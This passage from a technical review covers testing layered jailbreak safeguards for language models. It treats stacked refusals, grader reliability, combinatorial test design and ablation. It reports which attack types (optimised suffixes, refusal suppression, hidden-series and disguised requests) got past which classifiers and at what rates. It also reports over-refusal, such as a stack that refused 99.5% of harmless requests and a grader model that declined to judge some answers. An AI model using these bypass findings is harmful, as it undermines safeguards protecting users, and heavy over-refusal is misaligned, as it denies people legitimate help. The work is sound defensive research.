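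Two of the safeguards can produce this effect because they change how the model answers. The priming prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, and the aggregator has the model answer several garbled copies of the request, then follows the majority. Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer. The model might still answer with the priming prompt alone. With the aggregator alone, it might refuse one of four garbled copies, and the aggregator would still return an answer. In the stack, the model receives the priming prompt with each garbled copy and might refuse three of the four, so the aggregator would refuse the request.

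This invented example illustrates the mechanism that Alotaibi and Ahmed propose. The mechanism fits their result without the guard model, where the predicted rate was 56% and the measured rate was 82%. They report no test of the priming prompt and aggregator as a pair on harmless requests, so how much each contributes is unknown. They also suggest that the probes read activations that the other safeguards have already altered, but this is harder to reconcile with their description of the stack, in which the probes run on the original request before anything changes it.

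The safeguards' separate refusals overlapped considerably. If they had been independent, at least one safeguard would have refused 81% of the requests, instead of 60%. The overlap helps users, because when two safeguards refuse the same harmless request, the user loses only one answer. In the assembled stack, the new refusals cancelled out this benefit.

On 400 requests from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models often refuse, the predicted refusal rate was 90%, and the stack refused 398 (99.5%). Ordinary users would see lower rates, since both test sets contain requests that resemble harmful ones. The researchers set the thresholds of the filters and probes to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions. At the same threshold, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests.

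### How far to trust the grading

Another language model classified the answers as harmful or not, but its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases when it was given the same answer twice. The researchers therefore had it classify each distinct answer five times and used the majority verdict. When they split the repeated verdicts from one run into two sets, the sets had a correlation of 0.93. Separate attack runs had a correlation of only 0.62, so most of the variation between runs came from the attack.

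The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, disproportionately ones from successful attacks. A second grader from another developer classed 167 of the 240 as harmful. Counting these answers as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 points for most of the safeguards, but not for the guard model, which blocked nearly everything before an answer reached the grader. The comparison would therefore have understated the advantage of the guard model, the only safeguard that worked.

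One of the researchers also labelled 618 answers, most of them hard cases, without knowing the automatic verdicts. The researcher agreed with the grader on 79% of answers where its five verdicts were unanimous, but on only 56% where they were split, which is no better than chance. Using the human labels would raise attack success by up to 6 points per safeguard. It would still leave no pair of safeguards above the control, so the finding on correlation holds under both sets of labels. Errors of this size cannot explain a fall from 74% to 3%, but they make differences of a few points between weak safeguards hard to trust.

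### The second model and the limits of the design

On Llama-2, the sentence search succeeded on only 15% of attempts without safeguards, so several comparisons were uninformative. It never succeeded in 300 attempts against the full stack. The stack refused every harmless request in both test sets, but Llama-2 without safeguards had already refused half of those in JailbreakBench.

The control correlation was unstable. The first two runs on the undefended model correlated at 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that, which seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna. A third run lowered the average correlation to 0.30, and eight pairs exceeded that. Two runs aren't enough for a control because, with so few successes, a handful of goals can change the correlation substantially.

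Without the guard model, the component scores predicted 1.3% attack success on Llama-2, but the measured rate for the stack was 6.3%, about the same as the 5.3% for its best single safeguard. The gap between prediction and measurement runs in the same direction as on Vicuna. Search luck probably played a similar role on both models, and it should matter more when separate runs agree less.

Search effort also differed between the conditions. Each search against a safeguard started with the prompts that had worked best on the undefended model and improved them further, so the undefended success rate is a lower bound. This made little difference on Vicuna. On Llama-2, better prompts explain most of the apparent rise in attack success from 15% without the aggregator to 50% with it, because the prompts found in the search against the aggregator also succeeded 42% of the time on the undefended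 model.

The experiment tested only one ordering of the safeguards, single-turn attacks, and two small models from 2023, so its numbers should not be applied to a commercial stack. Its controls are easier to apply elsewhere, and they change how some newer results can be interpreted.

### Evidence from newer models

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested a three-part stack on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One safeguard marks the user's text as data that the model should not obey. Another adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations. The third has the same model reread its answer in a fresh context and replaces the answer if it looks harmful.

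With the marking alone, 20.3% of a fixed set of attacks against Qwen succeeded. Adding the reminder lowered this to 18.3%, and adding the output check lowered it to 9.7%. A second safeguard of the same type contributed little, as in most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's pairs. An attacker with ten adaptive attempts per goal still succeeded 45.0% of the time against the whole stack, compared with 56.7% against the marking alone. On Llama-3.1, the rates were 11.7% for the stack and 16.3% for the reminder alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

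Bayoumi and colleagues argue that safeguards based on the prompt share a failure mode. They point out that, of the goals the attacker reached past the marking on Qwen, it also reached 73% past the reminder. But it reached 60% of all goals past the reminder, so the implied correlation is only about 0.3. When they repeated their attack with a new seed, about a quarter of the individual outcomes changed, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4 for the undefended model. Two attacks on the same undefended model therefore seem to overlap at least as much as attacks on the two safeguards, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found.

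False refusals show no sudden jump. On Qwen, the stack refused 19.6% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, up from 9.6% without safeguards. If refusals by the output check are excluded, the marking and reminder together refused about 13%, close to the 12.4% for the marking alone.

Stacks did much better in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), which compared 15 defences, mostly on older models, and then tested three recommended combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The combinations reduced attack success by 85% to 100% on average and falsely refused 1.2% to 8.0% of requests in the same suspicious-sounding set that Bayoumi and colleagues used. The average reductions give equal weight to every attack, including one that succeeded on only 2% of goals before any defence, but the reductions were also large for strong attacks. On Gemini, the most protective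 combination cut one attack's success rate from 92% to zero and another's from 99.5% to 16.5%.

These stacks contain two to five dedicated classifiers, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed's had one effective safeguard and six weak ones. The attacks were also easier to stop in one respect, because Luo and Han chose attacks that had succeeded on undefended models and did not adapt them to the defences. The results support combining strong classifiers against known attacks, but do not show how the same combinations would fare against an adaptive attacker.

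Luo and Han's detailed figures also suggest that the safeguards overlap and interact. On Vicuna, one attack got past a pair of input classifiers on 19% of goals and past a set of output classifiers on 53%. If the two groups failed independently, the attack would have gotten past both on about 10% of goals, but it did so on 19%. On GPT-3.5, adding a safety reminder to these classifiers cut the same attack's success rate from 15% to 6% but raised another attack's from 1% to 7%. Tested alone, the reminder had barely affected the second attack. Each test used only 100 goals, so the increase of six successes may be noise, but testing the components separately could not have predicted it.

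Yang used much stronger models as judges and also expresses a stack's joint miss rate as the number of independent safeguards that would produce it. The two judges with equal miss rates of 10.5% count as about 1.3 safeguards, because 0.105 raised to the power 1.3 is roughly their joint rate of 0.05. When referrals to a human are counted as misses, pairs drawn from GPT-5.5 and three Claude models count as 1.2 to 1.4 safeguards. A pair from different companies, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, counts as 1.26, and the rule-based gate combined with one judge counts as about 1.9 to 2.1. All these safeguards judged the same unaltered actions, so the study measures how much their misses overlap and could not have detected an effect like the extra refusals on Vicuna.

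*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) provides a counterexample for usefulness. Its experiment stacked four defences that protect an AI agent's stored memories from planted text, and ran them on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with ordinary conversations only. The stack caused no detectable loss of accuracy. It used 4.5% more tokens, the sum of the 1.5% and 3.0% added by the two defences that call a model. But two of the four defences never fired, and a third blocked only 0.4% of conversation turns, so they had little chance to interact. None of them changes the model's instructions or rewrites the user's question, as the priming prompt and aggregator do.

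In none of these newer experiments did researchers predict a stack's attack success rate from separate adaptive attacks and then attack the assembled stack on a leading model. Strong protection makes that comparison difficult because few attacks succeed. Luo and Han left out the leading commercial models partly because almost every attack failed in pilot runs. Alotaibi and Ahmed also saw few successes against their full stack, where the prediction was 5 in 300 attempts and the result was 7. A conventional test comparing two separate samples would need about 7,000 attempts in each to detect a difference that small reliably.

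## Choosing which combinations of safeguards and attacks to test

Seven safeguards that can each be on or off form 2⁷ = 128 different sets, and Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked only a small fraction of them. In general, *k* on/off safeguards form 2ᵏ sets, so every added safeguard doubles the number. Order multiplies it further. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, worked with 13 defences for AI agents and counted the stacks that contain between one and four of them in a particular order:

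13 + 13·12 + 13·12·11 + 13·12·11·10 = 19,045

They gave each configuration 280 runs, so testing every stack would have taken about 5.3 million. They tested 66 configurations, including the undefended agent.

Attacks and operating conditions multiply the total again. With 128 sets of safeguards, ten attacks, five languages, three tool configurations and two model versions, there are 38,400 combinations, not counting repeat runs. Testers have to choose a small share of these, and statisticians and software engineers have developed several methods for choosing them.

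### Full and fractional factorial designs

A factor is anything the tester varies, such as whether a classifier is on, and its levels are the values it can take. A full factorial design tests every combination of levels, which takes eight tests for three on/off safeguards. From the results, the tester can estimate the effect of each safeguard, the interaction within each pair, and any further interaction among all three. Every test contributes to every estimate, since each safeguard is on in four tests and off in the other four.

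A fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen part of the full set. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give a four-test design for three switches. Here it is with safeguards as the switches:

| Test | Input classifier | Safety prompt | Output classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
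| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain each pair of settings exactly once. To estimate the effect of the output classifier, the tester compares the average result of tests 2 and 3 with that of tests 1 and 4.

Running only these four tests can give a misleading estimate of a safeguard's effect. Suppose no safeguard affects benign completion on its own, but the input classifier and the safety prompt together lower it from 90% to 70%. The test that combines those two gives 70%, and the other three give 90%. The output classifier then seems to raise average benign completion by 10 points, although it has no effect. This design confounds the output classifier's effect with the interaction between the other two safeguards, and no analysis of the four results can separate them. The design also never tests all three safeguards together, which is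 the stack that users would encounter.

Testing a larger fraction of the possible combinations reduces the risk of confusing one effect with another. Five safeguards can be switched on or off in 32 combinations, and testing 16 of them is enough to distinguish single effects from pair interactions if interactions among three or more safeguards are negligible. That assumption needs checking for a safety stack. For example, nobody knows how many safeguards were needed to produce each of the 23 extra refusals on Vicuna.

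### Building a covering array

A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of levels of any *t* factors appears at least once. With *t* = 2, the method is called pairwise testing. The tests are meant to find failures, so the combinations don't have to appear equally often.

Suppose a tester tests the same three safeguards against a plain harmful request, a role-play attack and an encoded request. With each safeguard either on or off, the full design has 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 tests. A pairwise array needs at least six, because it must include each attack with the input classifier on and with it off.

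Six are enough. Give each attack two tests with opposite settings, so that any safeguard that is off in one is on in the other. Every attack then meets every safeguard in both states. Next, look at the safeguards two at a time. Where two of them have the same setting, an attack's two tests cover "both off" and "both on". Where their settings differ, the tests cover the two mixed cases. The tester therefore chooses the settings so that any two safeguards match for at least one attack and differ for at least one other:

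| Test | Attack | Input classifier | Safety prompt | Output classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain request | off | off | off |
| 2 | Plain request | on | on | on |
| 3 | Role-play | off | on | on |
| 4 | Role-play | on | off | off |
| 5 | Encoded request | off | off | on |
| 6 | Encoded request | on | on | off |

If role-play succeeds whenever the output classifier is off, test 4 will show it. But the full stack is tested only against the plain request, so a role-play attack that defeats all three safeguards would go unnoticed. Two extra tests would cover this case. Each test also has to include multiple attempts, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

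The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. Kuhn and colleagues show an array of 13 tests that covers every three-way combination of ten on/off factors. For *n* factors with *v* levels each, the number of tests needed to cover every *t*-way combination grows in proportion to vᵗ log *n*. Adding a safeguard therefore requires few extra tests, while raising *t* by one multiplies the number of tests by roughly *v*.

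| Design for ten on/off safeguards | Tests | What testers can learn | What it confounds or misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 1,024 | Every single effect and every interaction | Nothing among the chosen factors |
| One-eighth fraction | 128 | Single effects and pair interactions | Confounds these with interactions among three or more safeguards |
| Three-way covering array | 13 | Whether any combination of up to three settings always causes a failure | Misses some failures that need four or more settings, and gives poor estimates of effect sizes |

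Some combinations make no sense. In OpenAI's two-tier monitor, the safety reasoner receives only what the fast classifier flags, so a test with the reasoner on and the classifier off would give the reasoner nothing to review. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) defines a test suite as containing only combinations that satisfy such constraints. It also lists tools that generate covering arrays, including PICT and NIST's ACTS.

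### How many factors software failures involve

Covering arrays are useful only if most failures depend on few factors. NIST researchers began collecting evidence on this in 1999. Kuhn and colleagues report the percentage of failures that testers could trigger with a given number of conditions or fewer:

| Software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
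| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security software | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

Researchers planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software, while those in the other systems arose naturally. Pairwise testing would have caught nearly all the medical-device failures but only 62% of those in the network security software. Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more.

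A later summary, NIST's *Our Research Program*, puts the maximum number of factors involved in a failure at six, based on thousands of failure reports. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors. It calls this "effectively exhaustive" but notes that it cannot guarantee finding every defect.

One possible explanation is how people write programs. Kuhn and colleagues examined 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software and found that 74% depended on one variable and 94% on at most two. If few branches depend on many variables, few bugs should either. A language model's refusals don't come from explicit branches like these, so the explanation gives little reason to expect the same pattern in refusals.

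### Whether the pattern holds for language models and attackers

*M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides unusually complete data on combined changes to a model's input. The study tested four models that answer questions about pictures. For each of 1,500 questions, Wan and Wang altered the picture in 20 ways, such as different strengths of blur, and the wording in 20 ways, such as typing errors, and tested all 400 pairings.

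Of the questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly after each alteration alone, the models got 26–29% wrong after at least one pair of alterations. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual pairs caused a failure, so the low average failure rate hid weaknesses in more than a quarter of these questions. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90% failed again, so random variation explains few of them.

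They also asked how many of these vulnerable questions a tester could find with only 25 pairings. Pairwise arrays, which treated the kind and strength of the two alterations in each pairing as four factors, found 53–57%. Testing the most severe alterations first found 65–68%, and testing in an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. A pairwise array catches every failure that two settings alone can trigger, so the 43–47% of vulnerable questions it missed must have failed only with particular combinations of three or four settings.

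In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) compared combinatorial testing, random selection of prompt features and their own guided search on safety questions. They described prompts by features such as topic, politeness, slang, persuasion and spelling errors, and had a language model write prompts to match. The combinatorial tests covered all four-way combinations of features. The guided search, an evolutionary method, scored how unsafe each answer was, then kept and recombined the feature combinations that produced the most unsafe answers.

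Across six models, the four-way method did about as well as random choice. The guided search produced failure rates 2.2 times as high on average as the best alternative, and 2.5 times as high in a separate test of car navigation assistants. The unguided methods found a wider variety of failures on several weaker models, but the guided search found a slightly wider variety on GPT-5-Chat, the hardest model to break.

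Like the guided search, an attacker looks for failures deliberately. Ordinary users seldom meet a failure that needs four unusual conditions, but an attacker who discovers it can create those conditions every time. NIST's percentages measure how many known failures are simple, not how hard the remaining ones are to find on purpose. Kuhn and colleagues also suggest that testing and use remove simple failures first, so the remaining ones involve more factors.

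Security flaws in ordinary software, however, are not necessarily complicated. Among 3,045 publicly reported flaws that let attackers crash or block a service, one condition was enough to trigger 93%, and three were enough for all of them. But these figures cover only flaws that have already been found. Testers can also usually list the inputs to conventional software, whereas nobody can list every way to phrase a harmful request, and testing with a covering array gives no evidence about wordings that correspond to none of its levels.

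A reasonable compromise is to use a covering array for the factors a developer controls or can list, such as safeguard settings, languages, tools and model versions, and to run an adaptive attack against the configuration in each row. The array spreads testing across configurations, and the attack searches for the rare prompt that defeats each one. This approach still doesn't measure the size of any interaction. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that earlier combinatorial methods for deep learning aimed at diversity and coverage and did not model how interactions affect behaviour.

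### Measuring an interaction

Measuring how two safeguards interact takes four configurations. Let Y₀₀ be the result with neither safeguard, Y₁₀ the result with only the first, Y₀₁ with only the second, and Y₁₁ with both. The interaction contrast is:

Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

This equals (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) − (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀), the effect of the first safeguard when the second is present minus its effect when the second is absent. If the contrast is zero, the two safeguards' effects are additive.

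Chen and colleagues published all four results for a pair of defences against prompt injection. Content delimiters mark where outside text begins and ends, and a tool filter limits the tools the agent can use. The figures are percentages of runs, and the contrasts are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Neither | Delimiters only | Tool filter only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent completes the user's task while under attack | 63.8 | 48.3 | 52.9 | 75.0 | +37.6 |
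| Attack succeeds | 13.3 | 11.2 | 4.2 | 0.4 | −1.7 |
| Agent completes the task with no attack | 80.0 | 92.5 | 52.5 | 77.5 | +12.5 |

Under attack, the delimiters alone lowered the agent's task completion by 15.5 points, and the filter alone lowered it by 10.9. A developer who added the two effects would expect an agent with both defences to complete 37.4% of tasks. It completed 75.0%, so the interaction was +37.6 points. Adding the filter to an agent that already had the delimiters raised completion by 26.7 points.

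The attack success figures need more care, because an interaction can depend on whether effects are added or multiplied. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time, and two safeguards each stop half of the attacks that reach them. Either one alone leaves 30%, and both leave 15%. The contrast is 15 − 30 − 30 + 60 = +15 points, although neither safeguard changes the proportion that the other stops. Testers should therefore also compare the measured rate with the rate predicted by multiplying the original success rate by the proportion that each safeguard lets through. For delimiters and the filter, this predicts about 3.5%, and the measured rate was 0.4%, or one success in 240 runs. The pair did better than independent safeguards would have, but the contrast of −1.7 points makes the interaction look negligible.

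### Why interactions need more data

An interaction contrast combines the random error of four results. Suppose each configuration gets *n* runs and single results have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect of one safeguard, measured across all four configurations, has a standard error of σ/√n, while the interaction contrast has a standard error of 2σ/√n. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the single effect therefore takes four times as many runs. If the interaction is half as large as the single effect, detecting it equally reliably takes sixteen times as many.

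When success rates are near 50%, a test needs about 200 runs per configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point average effect, and about 800 to have the same chance of detecting a 10-point interaction. Testing many pairs also produces false positives. Even if no safeguards interact, testing all 21 pairs of seven safeguards at the usual 5% threshold will show about one apparent interaction on average.

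In the tool-filter example, each configuration had 240 attacked runs, and the interaction of +37.6 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25 to 50 points if the runs were independent. The benign interaction of +12.5 points comes from only 40 runs per configuration. Its standard error is about 13 points, so the true interaction could easily be zero.

Chen and colleagues later doubled the sample for the pair and the undefended agent. With old and new runs combined, the pair's task completion under attack fell from 75.0% to 64.6%, compared with 61.5% for the undefended agent. In the new runs alone, the pair completed about 54% of tasks and the undefended agent about 59%, so the pair's advantage disappeared. Results that stand out among many often weaken when retested. The pair had one of the highest scores of the 66 configurations, and part of that score was probably luck.

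The interaction may still be real, because each defence alone did worse than no defence in the original sample. But Chen and colleagues did not rerun the single defences, so the interaction cannot be recalculated on the new tasks. A second benchmark gave an interaction of the same sign, +20 points, but its size remains uncertain because there were only 20 attacked runs per configuration and the standard error was about 22 points. A developer who wants to confirm an interaction has to repeat all four configurations.

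### How CASCADE narrowed the choices

In CASCADE, Luo and Han had 19 attacks and 15 defences to choose from. The defences alone form 32,768 possible sets, without counting different orderings. Luo and Han narrowed the options in four steps and attacked 41 defended configurations.

They began by sorting the 19 attacks into five groups, and gave every attack within a group the same number of tries, between 5 and 80 per harmful goal. A goal counted as reached if any try worked. The number of tries strongly affects the success rate. Harmful requests with no jailbreak succeeded against Vicuna on 58% of goals within 5 tries and 98% within 80.

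Luo and Han ran the attacks on six undefended models and kept five of the attacks. Two add text that researchers optimised on other models, one tells the model not to use the language of refusal, one hides the request in a series of harmless-looking questions or a game, and one has a language model disguise the request. They dropped the attacks that ask the model to adopt a persona without rules, because these did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

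Luo and Han then assessed usefulness before measuring any protection. The defences were input classifiers, prompt changes, and output classifiers. A judge model compared the defended models' answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model. For each type and each number of defences used together, Luo and Han kept the four configurations that best preserved answer quality.

The researchers tested the remaining 33 configurations against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The best single input classifier reduced attack success by 79.9% on average, and four together reduced it by 95.4%. For output classifiers, the figures were 70.8% and 87.6%. Changes to the prompt were much less effective. The best single change reduced attack success by 18.1%, and the best combination reduced it by 30.5%, though that result depended on the order of its two parts.

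In the last step they combined the preferred configurations of each type, again ranked by answer quality, and attacked eight of the resulting stacks. They recommended three configurations for different priorities:

| Priority | Safeguards | Attack reduction on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | Change in answer quality | Added delay | Attack reduction on GPT-5.4-mini | Attack reduction on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
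|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two input classifiers, a safety reminder, three output classifiers | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Usefulness | Two input classifiers, two output classifiers | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| Efficiency | Two input classifiers | 86.7% | −9.6% | none | 90.4% | 84.8% |

The stack with six safeguards preserved answer quality slightly better than the one with two. The choice of safeguards mattered more for usefulness than their number.

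The check on newer models used 200 harmful goals, only 13.5% of which overlapped with the original set. The security stack raised answer quality by 1.4% on GPT-5.4-mini and lowered it by 0.5% on Gemini. Luo and Han had chosen the stacks using older models, so the strong protection and small effect on answer quality are unlikely to be specific to Vicuna.

The averages still hide weak points, and an attacker would choose the attack that works best. On Gemini, the efficiency stack reduced attack success by 84.8% on average, but the attack that uses a language model to disguise requests still succeeded on 57% of goals.

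### Comparing CASCADE's output classifiers with independence

Luo and Han report that two output classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, each reduced attack success when used alone, the first by 67.0%, leaving 33.0%, and the second by 70.8%, leaving 29.2%. If they worked independently, using both would leave 0.330 × 0.292 = 9.6%, a reduction of about 90%. The measured reduction was 83.7%, which left 16.3%, or 1.7 times the predicted amount.

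This calculation is only a rough guide because both reductions are averages over five attacks and two models. Doing the multiplication separately for each attack and model, then averaging the results, predicts a reduction of 83.6%, almost exactly what Luo and Han measured. Differences in difficulty between attacks, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, explain nearly all of the gap between the original calculation and the measured average.

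The match does not show that the classifiers are independent on each attack. On Vicuna, the percentages of goals reached were:

| Attack | Past Llama Guard 3 | Past WildGuard | Past both, if independent | Past both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised template | 6 | 24 | 1 | 4 |
| Optimised suffixes | 13 | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Suppressing refusals | 4 | 9 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Request hidden in a series | 97 | 65 | 63 | 56 |
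| Disguise by a language model | 39 | 38 | 16 | 11 |

The pair of classifiers did worse than predicted against the three attacks it mostly blocked and better than predicted against the two strongest, so the prediction errors cancel in the average. The pair can do better than predicted because different prompts for the same goal may get past each classifier even if no single prompt gets past both. With 100 goals per attack, several of the differences could also be due to chance.

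An estimate of how safeguards combine can be right on average but wrong for the attack a developer cares about. Developers should at least make a separate estimate for each attack.

### What a stage-by-stage search can miss

Luo and Han chose attacks that worked on undefended models, which may have excluded some designed to fool a particular classifier. They argue that picking attacks against particular defences could bias the comparison, and that testing every attack against every defence would take too many resources. Both are fair reasons for a study that compares defences. But a developer who has already settled on a stack no longer has to treat rival defences equally, and can use all their testing resources to attack that stack.

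Small differences between the stacks may also be unreliable. The two input classifiers in the usefulness stack blocked every prompt of one attack when tested alone. After Luo and Han added two output classifiers, the same attack succeeded on 3% of goals for both models. Adding classifiers that can only block should never help an attack, so this rise probably came from variation between runs or a quirk of the test software.

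The search can also discard good combinations. Luo and Han acknowledge that safeguards of different types may interact, and that two configurations that look poor separately may work well together. Chen and colleagues' tool filter may be an example. Alone, it cut benign completion from 80.0% to 52.5%, so a search that first ranked safeguards by usefulness would probably have rejected it. With delimiters added, benign completion was 77.5%, or 70.0% in the larger sample, and attack success stayed at 0.4%. To catch such cases, a developer can use the final round to test a few rejected safeguards together with the remaining ones.

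## Using ablation to find out which safeguard does the work

Developers whose stack works will want to know which safeguards are responsible. They usually find out through ablation, which means removing or disabling a component to see what changes. The result depends on which configurations they compare, what happens to the requests the missing safeguard used to handle, and whether attackers can respond to the change.

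### Three ways to assign credit

Suppose attacks succeed 80% of the time against an undefended model, 10% with safeguard A alone, 10% with safeguard B alone, and 8% with both.

One design adds a single safeguard to the undefended model. Adding either A or B lowers attack success from 0.80 to 0.10, so each gets credit for 0.70. Another design removes a single safeguard from the full stack. Removing either A or B raises attack success from 0.08 to 0.10, so each gets credit for only 0.02. The two credits add up to 1.40 in the first design and 0.04 in the second, although the full stack lowers attack success by 0.72.

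The Shapley value, from game theory, averages a safeguard's credit over every order in which a developer could add the safeguards. A's credit is 0.70 if it is added first and 0.02 if it is added second, so its average is 0.36. B's average is the same, and the two add up to exactly 0.72. These orders are used only to calculate credit and are unrelated to the sequence in which the safeguards run.

For *n* safeguards, let v(S) be the reduction in attack success when the set S is running. The Shapley value of safeguard *i* is:

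φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of safeguards in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the safeguards in S come before *i*. With two safeguards, A and B, the set before A is either empty or contains only B, and each case has weight one half.

| Design | Credit for A | Decision it serves |
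|---|---|---|
| Add A to the undefended model | 0.70 | Which safeguard to deploy first, or to rely on if the others fail |
| Remove A from the full stack | 0.02 | Whether to switch A off while B keeps running |
| Shapley value | 0.36 | How to divide credit or a budget among teams |

A's removal value of 0.02 applies only while B works, so it does not show that A is dispensable. If an attacker finds a way around B, attack success is 0.10 with A in place and 0.80 without it. Attack success is also 0.80 if a developer sees that A and B each have a removal value of 0.02 and removes both. In SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's own refusals would have had a removal value of zero, because the classifiers would have blocked whatever the refusals blocked.

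Removal values can also be low without overlap. A and B each let through one attack in eight. If they did so independently, attack success with both would be 0.0125, and removing either would raise it by only 0.0875, far less than the 0.70 reduction each achieves alone, because a safeguard added last has fewer attacks left to stop. Some safeguards account for most of the reduction in attack success under either design, as the guard model did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-part stack.

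Calculating exact Shapley values for seven safeguards requires testing all 128 configurations. Testers can instead estimate the values from a random sample of orders, and ten orders need at most 62 configurations. The Shapley value also does not select the best combination, because two near-duplicates such as A and B can both score higher than a third safeguard that would complement either of them. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) uses the same formula to credit attacks, rather than safeguards, for their contribution to a defence built from them, and treats choosing a subset as a separate problem.

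Evaluators should repeat each of these calculations for benign completion, since some components exist to protect usefulness. For example, *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, uses a lenient judge of tool calls. Replacing the judge with a strict rule left attack success at 0% under the one attack tested, so by that measure the judge contributed nothing. But benign completion fell from 70.6% to 64.7%. The published rates are all multiples of 1/34, so the drop may be as small as two tasks.

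### What "switched off" means

Many safeguards receive only the requests that an earlier one sends them, so before removing such a safeguard, testers have to decide where those requests will go. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) measured how much this choice matters in BARBICAN, a gateway their research group built to screen AI agents' tool calls. BARBICAN's early stages sort inputs by rules and similarity to known attacks, then send borderline cases to a small neural classifier. The researchers ran 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, and switched off the classifier in three ways.

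| What happens to the borderline inputs | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| The gateway treats them as allowed, subject to a later check | 674 |
| They stay under review, and a default rule blocks most of them | 135 |
| The gateway's own fallback treats them all as malicious | 12 |

An ablation table would normally list one of these numbers as the classifier's contribution. The largest is 56 times the smallest, and the difference is not due to how well the classifier works.

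Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend also running a substitution test, which leaves the safeguard in place but replaces its verdict with a constant. When every verdict was "malicious", BARBICAN caught 12 more attacks than with the real classifier and blocked no additional harmless prompts. When every verdict was "benign", it missed 140 more attacks than with the real classifier. A classifier in that position could affect only these 152 inputs, all of them attacks, so none could do better than always answering "malicious".

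The classifier had so little influence because of its position. About 97% of the 7,453 inputs it received were attacks, and BARBICAN's other rules blocked the 237 harmless ones whatever the classifier decided. Replacing it with a much stronger classifier changed 16 decisions. Putting the stronger classifier in an earlier stage, where it helped decide which inputs counted as borderline, changed 1,015 decisions.

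This will not be true of every stack. The researchers also simulated a stack from public classifiers in which 48% of the borderline inputs were attacks, and its second classifier made 519 more correct decisions than the better of the two constant verdicts. But developers seldom make this comparison. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined a sample of 19 layered defences against prompt injection. For 16 of them, developers measured contributions by removing or isolating parts, and none tried a constant verdict. Only one fully explained what happened to the inputs of a removed part.

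### Frozen attacks and attackers who adapt

All these BARBICAN runs used a frozen attack set, so every configuration faced the same prompts. Evaluators can instead let the attacker search again after each change, which may lead them to credit different safeguards.

Suppose a product launches with a filter A that blocks encoded text. Testers collect 100 prompts that get past it, and the developer then adds a classifier B that recognises harmful requests in plain language. The testers replay their prompts against each configuration, then repeat the ablation with an attacker who adapts. In this invented example, the attack success rates are:

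| Configuration | Frozen prompts | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10% | 15% |
| B only | 10% | 80% |
| A only | 100% | 100% |

Removing A changes nothing with the frozen prompts, because the testers had selected prompts that A misses. The adaptive attacker notices that A is gone and sends encoded requests, which B can't read, so A's removal value is 65 points instead of zero.

Testing on a frozen set of attacks can also overstate a safeguard's effectiveness. An ablation using only fixed adversarial suffixes would have made the likelihood filter look like one of the strongest safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, although it stopped none of the fluent prompts.

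Adaptive ablation needs a separate search for every configuration, with the same budget and several random seeds. Differences of a few points may still come from luck in the search. When safeguards only block and never alter text, any prompt that beats the full stack should also beat the stack with one safeguard missing, so testers can reduce this problem by giving the attacker those prompts as a starting point. Frozen sets remain useful for checking whether an update has weakened protection against known attacks.

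### A rate limit that stopped the test

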